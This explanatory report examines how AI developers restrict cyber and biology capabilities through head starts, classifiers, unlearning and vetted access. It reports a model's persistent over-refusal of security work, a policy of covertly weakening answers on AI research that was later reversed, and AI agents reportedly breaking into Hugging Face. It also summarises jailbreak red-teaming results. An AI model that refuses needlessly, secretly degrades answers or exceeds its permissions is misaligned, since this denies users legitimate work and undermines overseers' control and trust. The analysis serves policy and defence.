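Suppose that these attempts succeed half the time for both sides. On average, the defender then ships the patch in round 7 and the attacker strikes in round 5. If both sides get a new model that never fails, the patch ships in round 4 and the attack still comes first, in round 3. But if only the defender gets the new model, the patch ships in round 4, before the attack in round 5.

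The defender's advantage therefore depends on the gap between the two sides' abilities. Landolt and colleagues find that a period of defender-only access is the best policy across the range of inputs they tried, even after counting what the delay costs the developer. Those inputs are rather uncertain, because a panel of language models estimated how capable each side would be.

A head start also has to be long enough to use. In Commey's model, it works only if the chosen defenders deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute model and before the public release. Suppose that defenders deploy at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years. If both rates are constant, the chance of success is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>). With Commey's assumption that attackers take about 1.05 years on average, the results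 are:

| Average time to deploy protection | 3-month head start | 6-month head start | 1-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| 1 year | 20% | 32% | 44% |

Defenders who make repairs quickly do better with a three-month head start than slow defenders do with a year, so speeding up repairs helps more than extending the restriction.

### Did defenders use the time?

Large companies seem to have used it fairly well. Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the first progress update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

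Mosk compared thirteen Glasswing firms with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and took no longer than before to fix them. Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules, but Mosk found no sign that those rules or their effects changed around the launch.

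The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the share may have fallen largely because the firms disclosed many more flaws. Mosk's results are good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks became less common. They also don't show whether users installed the patches.

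Open-source software did much worse. Anyone can read and reuse its code, and volunteers often maintain it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published running totals. Openwall (2026), a security project, recorded the May totals for reports and patches on its mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November, which cover all of its Claude models:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
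|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled. In May, Anthropic pointed out that most maintainers were still early in their 90 days and that some patches go unannounced. It also said some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. By November, the 90 days had long passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those reports would still have no known patch. Duplicates may explain part of the gap. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them.

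Until someone fixes a flaw that Anthropic has found, attackers can exploit it as easily as before. There are too few people to check reports and write patches, and access to a better model for finding flaws doesn't change that. In June, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

Outsiders have also questioned how serious the flaws are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, written for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public ledger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also found 421 patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard but only 202 in the ledger. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce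 Schneier objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. Some secrecy is unavoidable until the flaws are fixed, but it means outsiders can verify only a small part of the results.

Attackers have not yet made much use of the flaws that AI finds. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counted 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI tools. Attackers were known to have exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. But *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the median time from disclosure to first known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80 in a year, which leaves less time for slow repairs.

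### Costs, favouritism and rivals

Everyone outside the chosen group has to wait. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but only about 200 organisations had them at the time. A small hospital could not use Mythos Preview to inspect its network, but it would still benefit when Microsoft or Cisco repaired the products it runs, and it could use weaker public models. One such model, Claude Opus 4.7, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for business customers.

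Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, also had no access to Mythos Preview. Mosk estimates that those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Firms outside the programme therefore got some extra scrutiny from researchers the model had displaced.

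The public also waited less time than the April announcement suggested. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* notes that Claude Fable 5 came out less than three months later. The model's cybersecurity restrictions let defenders keep their lead in writing exploits while the public got most of the other benefits.

Selected companies may also gain an advantage over their competitors. When OpenAI widened access to its own cybersecurity model in April, its researcher Fouad Matin said, "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". OpenAI had also begun with a limited group, but it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic defends its selection by saying it chose organisations whose failure would hurt the most people. For most of the partners added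 in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This criterion makes sense for security, but it favours companies that are already large, and users of Chinese and Russian software get no direct benefit.

A neutral body, rather than the developer, could decide who gets early access to a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, proposed a "staged release board" to do this. Testers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation might eventually take over work like Glasswing, but Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself.

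Finally, a rival may release an equivalent model before defenders finish. Wendi Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks, one of the Glasswing partners, expected this within weeks or months, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Researchers at the security company Aisle found that public models could already detect some of the same flaws. Aisle's chief executive, Stanislav Fort, thought a model's ability to write exploits was a better reason to restrict it than its ability to find bugs.

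Mythos Preview had a clear lead in writing exploits. On ExploitBench, a test of that skill, it scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model released in June. Also in June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, a head start is more valuable to defenders, because they will face such models whatever Anthropic does. But the head start is also short, and in the seven months after the launch, most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported had no known patch.

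## Can dangerous subjects be blocked while the rest of a model stays open?

Two months after limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders, Anthropic released a model of similar strength to everyone, restricting subjects instead of users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different blocks, so any real difference in performance between them must come from the safeguards. Comparing them is therefore a good test of how much this kind of control reduces performance.

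### What happens to a request

Suppose the hospital engineer asks Fable for a working exploit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the September version of the model, describes two automated checks. The first is a small detector called a probe, which screens all traffic by reading the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text). If a conversation seems related to cybersecurity, the probe passes it to a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block the request. Most requests never reach the larger classifier, which should keep the overhead down.

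Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges and on attacks that its own automated testers generated. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the AI takes many steps, because it thinks these tasks make widespread abuse possible.

If the system blocks the engineer's request, a weaker model answers instead, and the engineer sees a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page for the November version, Claude Opus 4.8 has handled blocked cybersecurity requests since launch, while the newer Claude Opus 5 now handles blocked biology requests. Businesses that connect their own software to the model must set up this fallback themselves.

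Fallback reduces the benefit lost when the classifier wrongly blocks legitimate work. The earlier worked example assumed that a blocked user gets nothing, so wrongly blocking 5% of coding and repair work lost 4.5 units of benefit. If a weaker model does that work 80% as well, the loss falls to 0.9 units. Fallback also limits a blocked attacker to what Opus 4.8 already offers the public. The classifiers triggered so consistently in cybersecurity tests that Anthropic considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

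When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it also began to require 30-day storage of all traffic on models of this strength, including traffic from business customers. The records help Anthropic detect attacks spread across many requests that each look harmless, which a system that checks one conversation at a time can miss. They also help it find false positives. Anthropic promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

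Storage is a drawback even for users whom the classifiers never block. A hospital, for example, may have strict rules about where patient records can go. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that keeps the records and runs automated monitoring on the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.2 without storage.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect estimates how likely a request is to be harmful and blocks everything above a cut-off. Anthropic deliberately sets the cut-off low enough to block some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

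The margin gives the classifier room for error. If the classifier slightly underestimates the danger of a harmful request, or an attacker makes the request look somewhat more innocent than it is, the request will probably still fall within the margin and be blocked.

Suppose a company receives 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. These invented figures show what might happen as the company widens the margin:

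| Safety margin | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 198 |
| Moderate | 5 | 792 |
| Wide | 1 | 2,475 |

If every harmful request would do equal damage, the leak rate falls from 20% to 1% as the false positive rate rises from 2% to 25%. The moderate margin blocks about 40 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Going from moderate to wide blocks about 420 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one. A wide margin therefore makes sense only when a single missed request could do great damage.

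The developer can move this boundary in either direction after release. Anthropic tightened its cybersecurity classifier at the end of June and loosened its biology classifier in August. A developer can also improve the classifier, which can reduce both kinds of error at once. The August change was partly a loosening and partly an improvement. Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, described harmless uses in more detail, took comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research.

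A developer can also set the boundary based on who is likely to be asking. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but still blocks searches in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. Anthropic reasons that defenders tend to have the source code for their own systems, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The hospital engineer could therefore check the hospital's own scheduling software, but not the program inside an infusion pump that the hospital bought. But an attacker could search the code of a popular open-source program as freely as its maintainers could.

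### What the published figures measure

Anthropic has published several figures on how often the safeguards get in the way, and they measure rather different things:

| Version | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Under 5% | Sessions with any fallback |
| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks in Anthropic's tests |
| Fable 5.1, September | 60% fewer | False positives in cybersecurity |
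| Fable 5.1, September | 5.1 points | Score below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench |
| Fable 5.2, November | 0.7 points | Score below Mythos 5.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science |

The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the 5% figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to block, so false positives disrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But a few people can be affected far more often than the average. If 4% of sessions belonged to biologists and security researchers, all of those sessions could fall back while the average stayed under 5%.

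Security professionals reported frequent blocks. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a research team at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even loosely related to security, including a request to read a blog post. The security researcher Matt Suiche found that asking it to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards, according to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*. These are anecdotes, but they are consistent with safeguards that have a very wide margin.

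The 60% figure for Fable 5.1 comes from ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’*. It is a relative reduction, so the share of harmless requests blocked could have fallen from 10% to 4%, or from 1% to 0.4%. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less than Fable 5 in a sample of purely defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to break-ins. It still blocked more than Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin.

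Test scores give a better idea of how much useful work the blocks prevent. Terminal-Bench tests an AI on tasks it must complete through a command line. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on this test in Anthropic's own results. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity safeguards, although the tasks weren't about cybersecurity. The two versions have identical weights, so Fable 5.1 lost those points only because of how Anthropic restricted it.

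On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it comes from a different test, so it doesn't show that Anthropic fixed the problem between September and November.

False positives disrupt long tasks more often because each step can trigger one. Suppose the classifiers wrongly block one step in 1,000, independently of the others. A ten-step task then has a 1% chance of at least one wrong block, while a 500-step task has a 39% chance. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's lead over weaker models is also largest on long, complex tasks, so falling back to a weaker model loses the most performance on those tasks.

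When Fable 5 came back in July after a brief suspension, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made the model worse. An outside testing firm took a day to show that the weights hadn't changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8, paddo reports. So users who get a notice on each fallback may still not know how much the fallbacks affect them overall.

### The near-total block on biology

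Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it blocked most questions about biology and chemistry. It said it was worried about well-resourced groups using the model for very risky research, and that the model had become better at practical scientific work. It later assessed that the Fable 5.1 generation could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

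Biology questions are difficult to divide into safe and dangerous ones. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. They developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why a dangerous project can pass for ordinary research. Well-informed attackers know this and can describe their work that way.

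The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. People could get Fable's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology homework, and health professionals could use it for more of their clinical work. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist was therefore not much better off in August than in June.

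Anthropic reported that its protein design experts worked about ten times as fast on parts of the drug design process with Mythos 5. Professional biologists who had only Fable 5 couldn't get that help unless they joined a verification programme.

The company defends the broad block by comparing it with a delay. A precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer, and everyone would have had to wait for the better model. Biologists would have had Opus 4.8 either way, but programmers and financial analysts would have gone without the better model in the meantime. This is a strong argument against withholding the whole model but a weaker one against a somewhat narrower block, because the case for that depends on how much help with weapons it would have let through. A single such leak might matter more than millions of annoyed users, and leaks are far harder to measure than fallbacks.

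### How well the blocks hold

The classifiers stopped every offensive cybersecurity task in tests where nobody tried to evade them. Real attackers will try, so tests in which people or programs look for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) are more useful. In one of these, an automated attacker could send up to 400 messages per task and return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the safeguards blocked it. SC Media reports that it succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, so neither figure measures how often serious attacks would get past the safeguards.

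Anthropic also invited outsiders to break the safeguards. About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours produced two jailbreaks for particular simple tasks, and none that worked across a wide range of tasks. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a method that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two days, it could get the model to take several harmful steps in a row, but not to complete a long attack. The institute warned that its testing time was too short for the results to show how strong the safeguards were.

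Anthropic thinks that preventing every broad jailbreak is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones require enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them on a large scale. This is one reason for storing traffic, which can reveal repeated attempts that the classifiers treated as separate conversations.

When an attack succeeds, it may reach only the weaker model. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model, Opus 4.8. That is reassuring about the strongest abilities, but Opus can still do some harm, and an attacker who gets nothing from Fable can use Opus directly.

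The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on what it adds to the tools attackers already have. In June, Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested on the exploit could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

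The jailbreak nevertheless led to a US export order on the model, and Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often and, if Anthropic's tests are right, prevents very little that attackers couldn't do elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in finding that the jailbreak was minor, but other laboratories can repeat the comparison because several of the models are public.

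Anthropic has since started working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for such cases. The scale would rate each jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on added ability. The scale could help companies avoid widening the safety margin every time someone finds a harmless gap.

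### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic originally had a different policy for requests about building the most advanced language models, such as setting up the systems that train them or designing specialised chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling the user. Willison (2026) quotes the disclosure from a 319-page system card.

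Anthropic expected its covert limits on Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic, but the protest began within hours of the release. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert objected to being secretly denied access to the best models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect monopolies. Goldman (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried.

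By then Anthropic had apologised and agreed to make the limits visible. Requests that trigger them now openly fall back to an Opus model, as happens in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic also amended the system card to match.

Anthropic hid the block because attackers can tell when they have hit a visible one and keep rewording a request until it gets through. The developer therefore has to make a visible block more robust, which takes time. A hidden block can be narrower, and Anthropic had hoped to release the model quickly with very few false positives, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When it reversed the policy, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

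Hiding the limits was a bad choice, even though the trade-off is real. A user who sees a notice can switch to another model, complain about a mistake or apply for wider access, but someone who gets a deliberately weakened answer may abandon a good idea because the model seemed unable to make it work. Users can't report false positives they don't know about, so few complaints would be poor evidence that the hidden block was accurate. Anthropic had also already accepted the risks of visible blocks in cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could kill people.

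### Removing the ability from the model

All these safeguards leave the dangerous ability inside the model. Etay Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, called them "speed bumps rather than barricades" in comments to SC Media, because determined attackers can keep looking for a way past them. A developer could instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, to try to produce a model that never had the ability. It could also try unlearning, or changing a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge.

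In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the data for some of them. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the missing subject, the filtered models showed substantial resistance to as many as 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens, or word fragments. This was more than ten times better than existing safeguards added after training.

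The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them or a search tool found. This limitation matters more for current systems, which routinely search the web and read long documents.

Filtering also depends on labelling huge amounts of text correctly. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tolerates some labelling mistakes. During training, it directs knowledge of a chosen subject into a separate set of parameters, which the developer can then delete. They used it to remove biology from a small model they had trained on English Wikipedia. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology took seven times as many training steps as after a standard unlearning method. When some labels were wrong, the method also gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing the chosen subject and keeping the model's other knowledge.

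Both experiments used models far smaller than Fable 5, and a larger model might work out much of what its developer removed. Anthropic's models made the virus-shell predictions without being specifically trained for them, which is reason to take that possibility seriously. Cybersecurity knowledge may be even harder to remove. Finding a flaw takes much the same understanding of code as repairing one, so a model that knew nothing about exploits might also be a worse programmer.

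Removal also takes the ability away from everyone. If Anthropic had filtered cybersecurity out of the training data, it would have had no Mythos 5 to give to defenders. Mistakes would take longer to fix, too. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier within weeks, but a developer that had filtered out too much biology would have to train the main model further to restore the lost knowledge. The modular training method described earlier could reduce both problems, but its researchers have tested it only on small models.

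Filtering dangerous material out of the training data still works after someone has downloaded or stolen the weights, so it is one of the few ways a developer of open weights can restrict a subject. A company that hosts its model could combine filtering with classifiers. It could filter out the small amount of material that is useful mainly for building weapons, and use classifiers for subjects that doctors, biologists and security engineers need.

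## Does it work to give vetted users more than the public?

A classifier that sees only the request can't distinguish a hospital engineer from a thief who asks the same thing, so it will either block both or help both, depending on how strict it is. Vetting establishes who is asking and what they need the answer for. Banks run similar "know your customer" checks on new clients.

Suppose that 10,000 people want working exploits and 100 of them are criminals. If vetting approves 90% of the honest applicants and 5% of the criminals, it admits 8,910 honest users and five criminals. A filter that checks only the text of requests could not separate the two groups if all 10,000 people typed the same words.

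These figures are invented, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't give real error rates in their descriptions of their programmes. The leak rate could also be well above 5%, because it measures harm rather than people, and a criminal who can fake a company or steal an identity is probably more capable than the 95 who failed.

### Matching the capability to the defender

Policy researchers use the term differential access for arrangements that give defenders more help than attackers. They distinguish three approaches, which get stricter as the capability gets more dangerous:

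- **Promote access:** The developer sets few limits and encourages defenders to use the capability, for example with early access or discounts. This suits low-risk abilities, and those that open-weight models already match.
- **Manage access:** The developer checks who users are and grants them specific permissions. This suits medium-risk abilities, such as writing exploits for security research.
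- **Deny by default:** The developer admits only a few carefully chosen defenders. This suits abilities that would give ordinary users something like a hostile state's power to attack.

To decide what access to give, a developer first tests what the model can do and estimates what other people could build with it. It then sets a goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could help. It considers how securely each defender could handle the capability and how many people depend on that defender's security.

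A large power company provides an essential service and may have staff who can use an exploit-writing model safely. A small hospital is just as important to its patients, but it may have nobody who can do this. The developer might therefore give the power company direct access and help the hospital through a security supplier.

Even under "deny by default", some defenders get access. Attackers may steal a model, build their own or use a slightly less capable open one, so a developer that refused every defender could leave defenders worse equipped than attackers. In the strictest version, a government or developer keeps the model to itself and uses it to run simulated attacks on other organisations' systems, so that those organisations can fix the weaknesses found.

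### From Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a trusted-access pilot in February, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Classifiers monitored all users for suspicious activity, and OpenAI warned that this might interfere with legitimate security work. Trusted access was meant to reduce that interference. Teams that needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. Trusted users were still forbidden to steal data, create malware or test systems without permission.

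In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the outer screening from general-purpose models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI recommends this tier for most defenders, including those who analyse malware or respond to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for teams that develop exploits or carry out authorised attacks.

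Individuals and organisations can apply for either tier if they do authorised security work. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts what they may use the models for, monitors them and requires legal attestations, which are formal statements it can hold them to. Since 1 September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key to log in, a small device that stops a thief from getting in with a stolen password alone.

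### What the completion test measures

OpenAI tested how often its models would carry out advanced cybersecurity requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no special access | 1.5% |

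The gap between the two Cyber models matters a good deal to people authorized to do this work. If each request succeeds or fails independently, a job that needs five requests has a 77% chance of finishing without a refusal on GPT-5.6-Cyber, but only 6% on GPT-5.5-Cyber. Security researchers had complained about the older model's persistent refusals.

Blue access makes almost no difference on this test because it removes only the outer screening, and the model's training still leads it to refuse. But the test leaves out most of the routine defensive work that Blue is for, so it is a poor measure of how useful Blue is. It may also understate what Blue users can get the model to do. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under the standard limits.

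The completion rates measure how much the programme unlocks, not how much harm it prevents, because a criminal with a stolen Red account would get the same 95%. To measure prevention, OpenAI would need to know how many attackers applied, how many gained access, and what the rejected ones managed to do with other tools.

There is some evidence that the work this access allows is valuable. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could give an attacker extra privileges. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an OpenAI customer, said the model took less than a day to complete tasks that earlier models had failed at over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. OpenAI chose Atkinson's comment, and its own staff found the flaws, so neither example tests whether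 the vetting works.

### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic's programme for security professionals originally had one level of access, limited to its Opus and Sonnet models. In October it added Mythos models and divided access into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives these terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
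| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Default limit on users | None | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual needs a paid account and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Red Team applicants must provide stronger evidence, such as professional accreditation or, for an in-house team, proof of an established security programme. They also have to run background checks and use devices that the organisation controls.

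Some activities are off limits at every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Approval for cybersecurity doesn't lift the biology blocks either. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application to the Specialized tier. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), existing members of Project Glasswing move into this tier and don't need new approval for current models.

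The Life Sciences Verification Program is newer, and Anthropic has published much less about it. In late August, Anthropic said it was setting up the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. On the same day, it offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions, but biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus models for their research. In September, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), by the life-sciences consultancy IntuitionLabs, described the programme as an invitation-only trial. Researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which doesn't include the number accepted.

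IntuitionLabs reports that classifiers still check approved biologists' requests to Mythos 5.1, but with a different threshold. This makes sense if the developer trusts a vaccine researcher with most of virology but still wants to block requests that have no plausible use in vaccine work.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting checks a person or company, but the model receives requests from an account. If someone steals the account, the vetting helps the thief, because the monitoring system treats requests for exploits as normal for an approved user.

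To make theft harder, OpenAI uses hardware keys, and Anthropic requires its Defense customers to replace API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will ban long-lived keys in that tier. A stolen key would then stop working within days, though a thief could still do damage in that time.

These measures do little to stop an approved employee who decides to misuse the model. Background checks may catch people with a criminal record, but not someone who hasn't yet committed an offence. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the target has approved each test in advance. An employee who intends to misuse the model can ignore this rule, though it does give honest teams clear guidance.

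Limiting the number of approved users reduces both risks. Suppose 200 organisations each have 75 approved users, and one account in 1,000 is stolen or misused each year. That would be 15 bad accounts a year, compared with five if each organisation had 25 users. Anthropic sets no default limit on user numbers for its Defense tier, and on Team plans it gives access to every user in the organisation, including people who do no security work.

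Monitoring can catch some of the misuse that vetting misses, and users who have proved their identity know that investigators could find them. But a monitor may still not know whether a user has permission to attack a particular system. Some organisations are also exempt from data storage when they use Anthropic's programme for internal work. They may have good privacy reasons, but Anthropic then has fewer records to investigate if one of their employees misuses their access.

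The tolerable amount of misuse depends on the capability. In the earlier worked example, restoring half of the legitimate exploit work was worth 5 units. If exploits could do 1,000 units of harm, raising the leak rate by half a percentage point would cancel that gain. It is therefore reasonable to have stricter checks for attacks on power grids than for malware analysis, even if they turn away many more honest people.

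Vetting users also does not stop the AI from exceeding its instructions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI was still investigating how its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but acknowledges that reduced safeguards carry risks from a model's behaviour as well as from its users. It strongly encourages Daybreak customers to turn on automatic review of risky actions.

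### Small and foreign researchers

Requiring certificates and company records favours people who already have them. An independent researcher can join Anthropic's Defense tier but can't apply for Red Team Access, however skilled they are. Small testing firms can qualify, but they need a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent client reference or similar document, so a talented newcomer with no clients would still fail.

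An applicant's location can also affect whether they get access. Anthropic considers the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone might divert the capability, and the risk that a government might force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These are real reasons for refusal, because even an honest researcher may live under a government that could compel cooperation. But they mean that some defenders will be shut out because of where they live.

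Developers can give users a model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access poses the greatest risk, because a user can keep steering the model towards something harmful. The company's Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot prompt Mythos 5, and a person must approve each patch.

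The small hospital could benefit from a service like this without employing anyone who qualifies for Red Team Access. The service is less useful to a researcher investigating a new kind of attack, because a fixed product is limited to the questions its designers expected. Attackers could also use a list of flaws, so the service still has to verify that customers own the code they scan.

Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. The credits address cost, which can exclude volunteers even if they would pass an identity check.

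### Who counts as trustworthy

Under vetted access, AI companies decide who can use the best tools to defend themselves. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security vendors wanted it for their products, so a vendor that was refused could lose customers as well as go without the protection. Axios also points out that selective access lets the companies limit dangerous abilities while still making money from them.

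Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but Anthropic also judges the new application, which is a weak form of appeal for a business whose products depend on the model.

Published criteria help somewhat. Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently, such as a listing in a public registry or a certificate from a recognised testing body, so much of the judgement already comes from outside the company. An independent body could take over the rest, and its approval could cover several AI developers, so a small firm would not have to prove itself to each one.

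Government involvement gives the decision more public authority, and officials may know about threats that an AI company doesn't. But the US government has its own interests, and an electric utility abroad may not want US officials to help decide whether it can test its own grid. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad.

### The cost of vetting at scale

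Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of users will probably need the most advanced tools. If 200,000 applied, vetting them at two hours each would occupy about 200 people full time for a year. At 20 hours each, it would take about 2,000 people. Some checks would need repeating as staff left and companies changed owners.

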